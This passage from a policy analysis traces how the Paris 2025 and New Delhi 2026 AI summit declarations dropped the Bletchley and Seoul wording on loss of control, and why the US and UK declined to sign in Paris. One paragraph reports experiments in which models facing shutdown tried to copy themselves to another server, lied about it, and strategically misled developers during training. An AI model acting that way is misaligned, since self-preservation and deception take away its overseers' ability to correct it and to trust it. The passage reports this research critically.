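Market concentration is the other danger in the text, though the governments present avoiding it as part of a priority and never call it a risk. The English wording, "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", is garbled and reads as if concentration drove the recovery. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), shows that the intended meaning is that avoiding concentration supports industrial recovery.

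The Paris statement ranks lowest on the three-step scale. The governments neither mention loss of control nor call for human oversight. Their closest wording is "human-centric", which does not require anyone to be able to monitor or stop an AI system.

The Paris statement is better described as dropping the loss-of-control wording than as softening it. A reader can follow its reference to Bletchley and Seoul back to the texts agreed there, but the governments commended the summits' contribution to cooperation on AI safety without repeating anything agreed at them. They used a stronger verb in paragraph 4, where they "reaffirmed" their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. They could have reaffirmed the Seoul statement in the same way.

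The word "statement" in the Paris document's title is thin evidence of reduced ambition. The Seoul ministers' text was also called a statement, and the French version of the Paris text, which is marked as a translation from English, is headed *Déclaration*. An essay on the trade website eTrade for all nonetheless cites the title as another sign of reduced ambition, on the grounds that earlier summits had produced declarations.

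Besides loss of control, the Paris statement leaves out a second severe risk that the Seoul ministers had named: that AI could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons.

### The drafts of January and February

The EU working party held three meetings on the draft. At the first, on 14 January 2025, the summit was second on the agenda, after a discussion of computing centres, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025). The Council secretariat arranged the 31 January meeting, a video call, three days beforehand. The summit was the only substantive item, and the document was still marked "to follow".

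The draft that Transformer leaked is dated 30 January, the day before that call. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025) lists a draft dated 31 January, which may well be the same text. The member states began voting on 5 February, the day after the Commission submitted its final version. According to the Council of the European Union, the secretariat extended the deadline twice before the vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February, with every delegation in favour.

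On 7 February the secretariat circulated the text again, "with a minor update in the title". This version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), can be compared with the leaked draft and the adopted text.

| Passage | Leaked draft, 30 January | Council version, 7 February | Adopted text, 11 February |
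|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| AI governance in other forums | "take notes of efforts and discussions" | "worked towards a mapping of existing areas" | "take notes of efforts and discussions" |
| Paragraph 5, on trust and safety | Commends the two summits, notes the commitments | Same | Same |
| Footnotes | None in the published copy | Civil uses of AI only | Civil uses only; founding members of the platform; a link to the UN's information society summit |
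| Loss-of-control wording | None | None | None |

After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final statement "identical to the leaked draft". That is nearly right, but one sentence was changed and then changed back. If the secretariat altered only the title on 7 February, as its cover note suggests, the member states had voted for a sentence about "mapping" AI governance that was no longer in the text four days later.

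A summit working group did the mapping. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explained in their joint *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states had taken part, along with companies, civil society groups and international organisations. The group had compiled a review of existing governance initiatives but decided not to publish it, because it relied on each initiative's own declarations, which the group could not check. About half of the eventual signatories cannot have been in the group, so "we have worked towards a mapping" would have been untrue for them. That may be why the older sentence returned, though no published document gives the reason.

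None of these changes affected the treatment of risk, and paragraph 5 is word for word the same in all three versions. If a government asked for loss-of-control wording after 30 January, the request failed. The drafts of 14 and 21 January are not public, so an early version may have contained such wording that was later removed.

Austria is the only member state known by name to have sent written comments. The Austrian Parliament's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records them under the date of 31 January, but only their title is public. Member states could also attach a statement to their vote. Italy used one to reserve the right to decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because too few details were available. No other government used a statement to regret the missing risk wording, which suggests that no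 member state felt strongly enough about it to complain on record.

### The Seoul promise on risk thresholds

In Seoul, governments had set a goal of developing proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and, as Transformer noted when it published the leak, no plan to develop them later. France and India, the co-chairs, had both endorsed the Seoul goal.

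The promise was loose enough to lapse without any government having to admit to breaking it, and that seems to be what happened.

The companies did somewhat better at keeping their Seoul commitments. Many had done so by February, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but none presented its safety framework at the summit. They used the event to launch products instead. The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* had described the summit as an opportunity to "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments, but RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks.

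The discussion moved to side events. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presentations on company frameworks and security threats took place in hotels around Paris, and that the participating organisations had arranged them hastily. CSIS found that some side events focused particularly on loss of human control. Specialists were still discussing the subject, but governments had no occasion to negotiate over it in the official programme.

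Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, said in an interview beforehand that AI companies had already made many commitments and that France preferred to make these fit together. This is a reasonable argument against asking companies for new pledges, but it does not explain why governments dropped work they had assigned themselves.

### Why France left loss of control out

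France had settled on a broader summit long before anyone drafted the statement. In their May 2024 text, the ministers at Seoul already called the next meeting the AI Action Summit. Haddad (2024), the host of the Washington AI Network podcast, used the same name when she interviewed Bouverot that July. Also that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control "to elevate its own vision for the future of AI governance".

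These dates count against US pressure as the explanation. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Such a demand may have reinforced France's choice, but France made that choice months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. The adopted text also mentions the United Nations and the environment, so if Washington did make the demand, France ignored much of it.

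Bouverot's own reason was a lack of evidence. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". In the interview before the summit, she said a little more carefully that there was no current evidence of AI escaping human control, and that the Bletchley summit had taken place at something of a science fiction moment, when ChatGPT was new and the public was excited. In her introduction to the press kit, she promised "a shift from science fiction to reality", and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

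Limited evidence existed by then, so Bouverot's "no evidence" was too strong, though she could fairly have said that nobody had seen a real escape. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research described an experiment in which leading models faced a fictional threat of shutdown. Some of them tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it when questioned. In the same month Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude strategically misled its developers during training. In the Seoul statement's terms, these tests were evidence of a propensity to evade oversight under artificial conditions, but they did not show that any model had the capability to escape its operators.

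She also said that France wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. That principle was bound to put loss of control at a disadvantage, because the scientists advising the summits disagreed about how likely it was. Ministers in Seoul had faced the same disagreement, and they responded by asking for more data while acknowledging the need to prevent misalignment. France could have kept the Seoul wording without taking a side on how likely loss of control was.

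Bouverot did see risks in AI, and is quoted in the French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* as saying that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks". But she had other risks in mind. In an opinion article before the summit, she cited a forecast that AI's energy consumption could increase tenfold by 2026, and called for less wasteful systems and new environmental standards.

Macron listed similar dangers in the foreword to the press kit, where he wrote of "legitimate concerns" about the reliability of information, the protection of rights and access for everyone. The summit had five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The trust track was the obvious place to discuss loss of control, but its programme covered cyber security, false information, discrimination and the serious risks of "malicious use". Bletchley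 had paired misuse with loss of control. France kept only misuse on the agenda, and the final statement left that out too.

French organisers did worry about control in a different sense, that of who owns and directs the technology. The press kit warns of growing inequality "between those who control and those who use" AI, and of progress concentrated in a small circle of private companies. It also counts only seven countries that take part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 that take part in none. A government that saw the problem this way was far more concerned that France, Kenya or India might depend on a few American firms than that those firms might lose control of their own models.

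Investment was another reason for optimism in Paris. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, delivered on the evening of 10 February, Macron (2025) announced 109 billion euros of private investment in France and said "we are back in the race now". He promised simpler rules and faster permits for data centres, and promoted France's nuclear electricity with "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". The word "risk" does not occur in the speech. But he was speaking to investors, and he said that leaders would discuss regulation and the public interest the next day.

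How far these commercial aims shaped the wording can only be inferred. Transformer described the summit as a showcase for French start-ups such as Mistral AI, and noted that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a Mistral co-founder. A host that wants companies to build data centres has an obvious motive to avoid a text about AI escaping human control. No French official is on record as giving that reason, though Bouverot openly gave her own.

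The size of the meeting is a weaker explanation. CSIS notes that Bletchley had about 100 participants while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, and concludes that consensus became much harder to reach. This may explain why the text as a whole is vague, but it explains less well why the text omits a subject that the host had already left off the agenda.

### What India did as co-chair

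According to the press kit, India sat on the steering committee, took part in all five working groups and co-chaired the group on global governance. Macron told investors that France and India had wanted to chair the summit together because he and Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared a belief in AI "au service de l'humanité" (in the service of humanity).

The best evidence of India's views at this stage is the joint statement on governance by Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. They warned that a "frenetic race" could become a "race to the bottom" in which countries lost sight of "the fundamental requirements of safety". The warning is stronger than anything in the summit statement. Their list of issues for AI governance runs from security and ethics to competition,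 military use and the preservation of languages, but it does not include loss of control.

Singh and Verdier also insisted that governance could take forms other than regulation, such as codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards. They considered public infrastructure and skills just as important as texts. Their group had spent seven months on this map of needs, but its discussions of how to make different countries' standards compatible were "inconclusive".

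No public source shows that India asked for the loss-of-control wording or for its removal. France had chosen the summit's direction by the middle of 2024, and India's appointment as co-chair became public only in January 2025. India was probably involved earlier, since the governance group had been meeting for months. Still, the most likely account is that France set the agenda and India was content with it.

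### The argument over the omission

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. His institute had urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. He wanted the next summit to address economic disruption and how to keep democracies in the lead, as well as the risks of AI.

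Their case rested largely on timing. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were predicting human-level AI within about two to five years, and the first three summits had been between six and nine months apart. If those forecasts were even roughly right, governments did not have time to spend a summit on other things and then start again. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, also argued that the damage from losing control could be so great that governments should act before scientists agree on how likely it is, as they have done with some environmental dangers.

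Critics of the Bletchley approach thought the earlier summits had done harm by monopolising attention. Margaret Mitchell, the chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that existential risk had drowned out other concerns, and that much of the talk about it gave policymakers nothing specific to do. Meanwhile, people were losing jobs, loans or medical cover because of faulty software. On this view, shifting a summit's focus to work, energy and access corrected a mistake.

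MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, made this argument most forcefully. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, does not oppose regulation and calls for rigorous testing of advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and disinformation. MacCarthy argues that "far-fetched" fears of extinction had damaged the reputation of the institutes doing this work. But MacCarthy exaggerates how narrow the earlier summits were, writing that Seoul emphasised safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", although the ministers had put innovation and inclusivity in the title of their statement.

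The two camps disagreed about whether loss of control was a realistic danger, which no summit text could settle. The claim that loss of control crowded out present harms is easier to check. If it were true, a text that left out loss of control should do more to address those harms. The Paris statement does so in some areas. It covers energy use and jobs, and Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, called the energy observatory an "important step forward".

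The Paris statement contains less about other present harms than the Bletchley Declaration, which listed fairness, privacy and bias mitigation among the matters that needed attention. None of those terms occurs in the Paris text. It also does not mention cyber attacks or biological weapons, the dangers MacCarthy wanted governments to concentrate on. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not "adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers already knew about. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

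## Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The United States and Britain had both accepted the Seoul wording on control, and both declined to endorse the Paris text, which lacked it. There is little evidence that Britain, which had started the summit series, refused because the text dropped the series' founding subject. There is also little evidence that France dropped the subject to please the new American administration, and much of the evidence about Washington points against a connection between the omission and the refusals.

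### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation and spoke on 11 February. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said that AI safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that his subject was AI opportunity. He argued that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs.

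JD Vance's best-known line in Paris was that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that calls for safety rules often come from companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. Near the end he softened this a little, saying he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters".

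The dangers Vance described in his speech came from people. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands". A sabre is dangerous only when someone uses it, so the comparison leaves out AI systems that no one controls. The anecdote is weak evidence on its own, but Vance did not address loss of control elsewhere in the speech either.

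Vance never mentioned the summit statement in his speech. According to the Law Gazette, the US declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign, so commentators have inferred them from the speech. It is decent evidence of what the administration thought about safety as a topic, and it suggests the administration would not have minded the absence of the Seoul wording. If France had copied the Seoul paragraph on evading human oversight into the Paris text, Vance would probably have had one more reason not to sign.

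### The phrases American negotiators disliked

Newspapers reported the actual objections. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, published in The Times on 11 February, reported that the US administration opposed the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove the phrase about international frameworks. In the Financial Times, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cited an official from a signatory country who had been present for the talks and said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. An earlier Times report, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described for RUSI, listed different objections and is the only one of these reports to include existential risk.

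| Reported American objection | Reported by | In the 30 January draft? | In the adopted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" | The Times | Yes | Yes |
| "International frameworks" | The Times | Yes | Yes |
| Multilateralism | Financial Times | Yes | Yes |
| The United Nations | The Times, cited by RUSI | Yes | Yes |
| AI's environmental impact | The Times, cited by RUSI | Yes | Yes |
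| Existential risk | The Times, cited by RUSI | No | No |

The reports are consistent, but they rest on fewer sources than the number of articles suggests. The Wire, for example, repeated the Financial Times account, and CSIS wrote only that the United States had "reportedly" chafed at these themes. No American official has confirmed any of this on the record. Still, the reported objections fit the speech fairly well. The administration wants AI free of "ideological bias", so it could easily object to the word "inclusive", and it wants more power stations, so it could also object to "sustainable".

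American negotiators reportedly lost every argument about wording that was in the text, which may be why they refused to sign. PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025) reports that a source close to the organisers told Reuters the refusal was expected.

### Whether the change of administration removed the wording

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the leaked draft without any loss-of-control wording is dated ten days later. The new government could have asked for a deletion in that interval, so the timing is worth examining.

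It seems unlikely that France removed wording on existential risk at the request of the United States. France would have had to grant that request within days while refusing the American requests about inclusivity, the environment and the United Nations. The American demand was also reported on 10 February, eleven days after the date on the draft. A demand made in the last days before the summit would have concerned wording that was no longer in the text, if it had ever been there.

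French officials probably did not trim the text after the November election to suit Trump's team, because they would have started with the title, which promises "inclusive and sustainable" AI. When Transformer published the draft in the week before the summit, it questioned whether the administration would sign, given the text's focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The French foreign ministry could have foreseen the same problem.

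A third possibility, that the wording lost its American advocate when the Biden administration left office, is more plausible and involves no demand. According to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast*, the statement was "drafted with input from the Biden administration". Biden's officials had endorsed the Seoul text, and his executive order had named the evasion of human control as a danger. They may have pressed France for similar wording over the winter, but Axios does not describe their input, and no published account says they asked for such wording.

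The draft that EU officials discussed on 14 January, while Biden was still president, could largely settle whether the Trump administration had the loss-of-control wording removed. The wording was probably already missing, given how early France had changed the agenda, and in that case the new administration cannot have removed it. If it was still there, it was dropped within sixteen days, a period that included the inauguration, and the case that Washington was responsible would be much stronger.

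### Britain's stated reasons

Britain, unlike the United States, explained why it did not sign. The prime minister's spokesman said that the government "agreed with much of the leaders' declaration" but objected that the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The Times printed both objections in full.

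Ministers gave the same explanation for months. A member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of the declaration and whether it would suggest amendments. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the two objections on 26 February but did not answer the question about amendments. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), used almost the same sentence in a letter to Lord Effingham. Neither minister explained what the harder questions were or mentioned loss of control.

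Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, gave slightly more detail. On the day of the refusal, she said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, MLex). A month later, she told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on every part (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). So Britain tried to change the statement. The paragraph on trust and safety is identical in the leaked draft and the adopted text, so any British amendment to it after 30 January failed.

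The anonymous explanations are harder to reconcile. A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", an odd complaint about a non-binding text that the government was publicly criticising as unclear. According to PYMNTS, a British government source told Reuters that there was specific language Britain could not amend, and that the approach in Paris differed from the one in 2023. This second-hand comparison with the 2023 Bletchley summit is the closest any British source comes to linking the refusal to the missing safety wording.

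The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with.

### What "national security" covered

The best contemporary guide to the phrase is the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had represented Britain in Paris. On 14 February, three days after the refusal, he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

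Those examples all involve a person misusing AI. They were not a complete list, so he could also have had loss of control in mind. RUSI quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. The quotation is undated, and Kyle was not talking about the Paris statement.

Later answers in Parliament link the two subjects more closely. In December 2025 an MP asked about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Narayan (2025), a junior technology minister, answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that loss of control "warrants close attention". The following February an MP asked how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "National Security", that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the AI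 Security Institute is researching it.

A heading on a written answer is weak evidence of government policy, and these answers came ten months or more after Paris. They show that British ministers could discuss loss of control as a security matter by then, but not that Downing Street had it in mind in February 2025. The simpler reading is that Britain wanted the passages on weapons and cyber attacks, which the Paris text also lacked, and that loss of control was at most one item on a longer list.

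### Whether London followed Washington

Many observers thought Britain's stated reasons were not the real ones. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed Britain's refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Figueiredo and Hersey mentioned speculation that Britain wanted to encourage further American engagement.

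The British government repeatedly denied that it had followed the United States. "This isn't about the US," Downing Street told the BBC. Asked on Sky News whether Britain had sided with the new US administration, the communities minister Alex Norris said "that's not how we make decisions", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that Keir Starmer's spokesperson said he was "not aware of the US reasons or position". The spokesperson's claim is doubtful, because Axios had reported a day earlier that the Americans were unlikely to sign.

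Britain's conduct that week supports its denials to some extent, though denials from an interested party count for little on their own. It signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the summit, although "sustainable" was one of the words that reportedly bothered Washington. Kyle also said on the eve of the refusal that Britain would not weaken its online safety rules to appease the United States and would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would involve American companies. A government that only wanted to please the White House would have avoided saying either.

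The two explanations are compatible. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, combined them in comments to Transformer before the summit. He complained that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and advised that if the Americans refused such a text, Britain should "strongly consider also declining". Signing a text that Britain thought weak would have set it against Washington for little gain. American refusal probably made Britain's decision easier, but no published document or statement by a named official shows that it was the deciding factor.

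### The two institutes after Paris

On the day Britain refused to sign, the prime minister's spokesman defended its record on safety by citing its support for "our AI Safety Institute". The government renamed the institute three days later. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a stronger focus on national security and crime, with a new criminal misuse team run with the Home Office. Kyle told reporters that the institute's work "won't change", according to Computer Weekly. He told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

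The institute's later work supports his view, at least on loss of control. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, its December 2025 report on frontier AI trends found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". In a debate the next month, a peer quoted a warning from the institute that is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration: unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

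The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its formal mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording covers loss of control but doesn't specify any particular hazard, so a future minister could drop loss-of-control research without changing the mission.

According to CSIS, rumours were already circulating in Paris that the American institute would also lose the word "safety" from its name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the centre to evaluate AI capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre was also to examine foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour. The announcement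 did not mention loss of control. Because loss of control is largely a future danger, it is hard to show that it is a "demonstrable" risk, just as it was hard to meet Anne Bouverot's demand for current evidence in France.

When they explained the new names, both governments stressed the weapons risk that ministers had recognised in Seoul and left out the evasion of human oversight. Unlike its American counterpart, the British institute continued to publish about evasion of oversight.

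### What can be attributed to each government

The United States is on record as refusing to sign. It probably refused over inclusivity, sustainability and multilateralism, as two newspapers reported and a speech suggests. There is much weaker evidence that Washington had the loss-of-control wording removed. That claim depends on a second-hand account of one Times report, and the only leaked January draft already lacked the wording.

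Britain's two official objections are well documented but vague. Clark's answer shows that British negotiators asked for changes on security, but nobody has published what they asked for. Their requests may have partly concerned loss of control, given Kyle's views and Britain's history with the subject, though no minister has said so.

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, though it mentions neither safety nor risk. This was to be expected of the Trump administration, but Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with the view that it refused to sign in Paris to defend the Bletchley agenda, because the same objection would have applied more strongly in New Delhi.

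## The New Delhi declaration of February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with China and Russia. The declaration does not address loss of control or contain the words "safety", "risk", "control", "oversight" or "frontier".

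The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a preamble, seven short sections and a conclusion. The sections follow the summit's seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, pointed out after the summit that the words "risk" and "safety" were missing. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, made the same point about frontier AI. The text also lacks several related words, including "harm", "misuse", "alignment" and "governance".

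The New Delhi declaration ranks with the Paris statement at the bottom of the scale, though it is even less informative. In Paris, governments named one risk, to the integrity of information, and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The New Delhi declaration mentions no earlier summit, only "existing international and other initiatives". Nothing in it indicates that governments had ever worried about AI evading human oversight.

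### The section on secure and trusted AI

The declaration comes closest to the old agenda in a three-sentence section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". According to its first sentence, advancing "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to maximising social and economic benefits. That sentence presents security as a way to help people adopt AI and does not describe what could go wrong without it.

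The New Delhi declaration leaves out the word "safe" when it describes the AI it calls for. Leaders in Seoul had called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the Paris statement had the same three words at the end of a longer list. The New Delhi version keeps "secure" and "trustworthy" and adds "robust". The earlier phrase was standard in AI diplomacy by 2026, so the omission of "safe" is unlikely to be an accident.

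In computing, security usually means protecting a system from people who want to attack, steal or misuse it. Safety is broader and includes harm that a system causes with no attacker involved. If a model copied itself to another server against its developer's wishes, most specialists would call that primarily a safety problem. Leaving out "safe" therefore removes the word that most naturally covers loss of control. The distinction is not firm, since Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, researches loss of control. A British official could read "secure" as including loss of control, but the declaration does not require others to read it that way.

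In the next sentence, governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It is unclear what this refers to, including whose security is meant and against what. Ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe risks", and even the mild Bletchley phrase included "issues of control". "Aspects" is more neutral than either, and "potential" makes the aspects hypothetical.

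The New Delhi declaration faintly echoes the Seoul ministers' call for more data. It includes a general call for more understanding but omits the point about prevention that accompanied it in Seoul.

The sentence goes on to list things whose importance governments recognise:

- security in AI systems;
- "industry-led voluntary measures";
- the adoption of technical solutions;
- "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

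This list takes the place of the risk thresholds in the Seoul statement, but it lets companies lead and choose whether to act. The reference to policy frameworks leaves some room for law. The EU could read the phrase as covering its AI Act, and a government that wanted no new regulation could also endorse it.

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Singh and colleagues. The companies agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Neither promise has much to do with severe risks. IAPS calls the commitments a retreat from the companies' Seoul commitments, though it adds that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised there.

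Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that human-level AI could arrive within five years. Loss of control came up often at side events but was largely absent from the public discussions among political and industry leaders, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing by the advisory firm DGA Group.

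The section's last sentence concerns the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools. Governments "recognize the development of" the Commons, so they acknowledge little more than that someone is building it. They also call it "voluntary and non-binding". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and governments "take note of" an initiative six times.

### The drafts of 10 and 13 February

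The two surviving drafts both come from the EU's approval procedure and are now public, though marked LIMITE. The secretariat of the Council of the EU sent the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) to national officials on 10 February. The Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) followed on 13 February, six days before the date in the declaration's preamble.

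The section on secure and trusted AI is identical in the two drafts and the final text. The changes elsewhere correct the English. "Complimentarily" became "complementarity", and "we will work to fostering" became "we will work to foster". Both drafts left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B", "C". If anyone removed safety wording from the declaration, they did so by 10 February.

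The cover note of 10 February describes the text as "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, probably from the previous few weeks. The Commission's notice of 15 January referred only to "a statement or declaration" and "possible related documents", according to the Council of the European Union. That vagueness suggests EU officials did not yet have a settled text, though it may be the standard wording of such notices. The working party was due to consider the notice on 22 January.

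No January draft or comments from member states have become public. Member states had little time to comment, since the register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) shows that the procedure had reached its second and final step by 12 February. The surviving papers don't show whether India's first draft mentioned safety, and the word "revised" doesn't show that anyone removed a reference to it.

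### Who signed, and how many

India's government had planned to release the declaration on 20 February but held it back until Saturday, 21 February, to collect more signatories, as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported. On 20 February the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70, according to TIME. More governments joined after the release, which is the main reason published signatory counts differ.

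| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| 23 February 2026 | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| Latest official list | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The count at release comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Two days later, MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported 89 countries and organisations, which matches the names listed in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The foreign ministry has since added Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala to its list. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

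Several other published figures are wrong. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* gives 89 countries and the EU, and Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations. Both errors seem to come from mistaking the combined total of countries and organisations for the number of countries. The latest list has 90 countries. A count of 91 also appears, for example in CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, and may date from when two of the three late joiners had signed.

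The list of endorsers is by far the broadest in the series and includes Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Of the 27 countries that had endorsed the Seoul wording on AI that evades oversight, all except Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no such wording.

### New names for old projects

In December 2025, two months before the summit, Indian officials were still using the word "safety" freely. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, announced a conference of the summit's "Safe & Trusted AI" working group, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The group was to examine how to establish an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South. According to IIT Madras (2025), participants discussed the Commons under that name at the conference on 10 and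 11 December.

By 10 February, the draft declaration used the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and called the project the "Trusted AI Commons", so both changes happened within about two months. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, shows that the declaration also dropped a word from other titles.

| Name used by the organisers | Name in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI (working group) | Secure and Trusted AI (section heading) |
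| AI Safety Commons | Trusted AI Commons |
| Guidance Note on AI Governance | "voluntary guidance note" |
| Inclusion (working group) | Access for Social Empowerment (section heading) |
| Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | Probably the unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform" |

The last row is an inference, since the declaration does not name the platform, but the description fits the Alliance, and no other document on the list fits as well. Together, the changes removed "safe", "safety", "governance" and "inclusion". The drafters seem more likely to have worked from a list of words to avoid than to have made each change separately.

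Indian officials endorsed a declaration that contains neither "safety" nor "risk", although they evidently did not regard the words as taboo. The Safe and Trusted AI working group kept its name, and the Carnegie Endowment still introduced Ravindran as its co-chair when it interviewed him after the summit. Global Government Forum quotes Vaishnaw as calling for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI".

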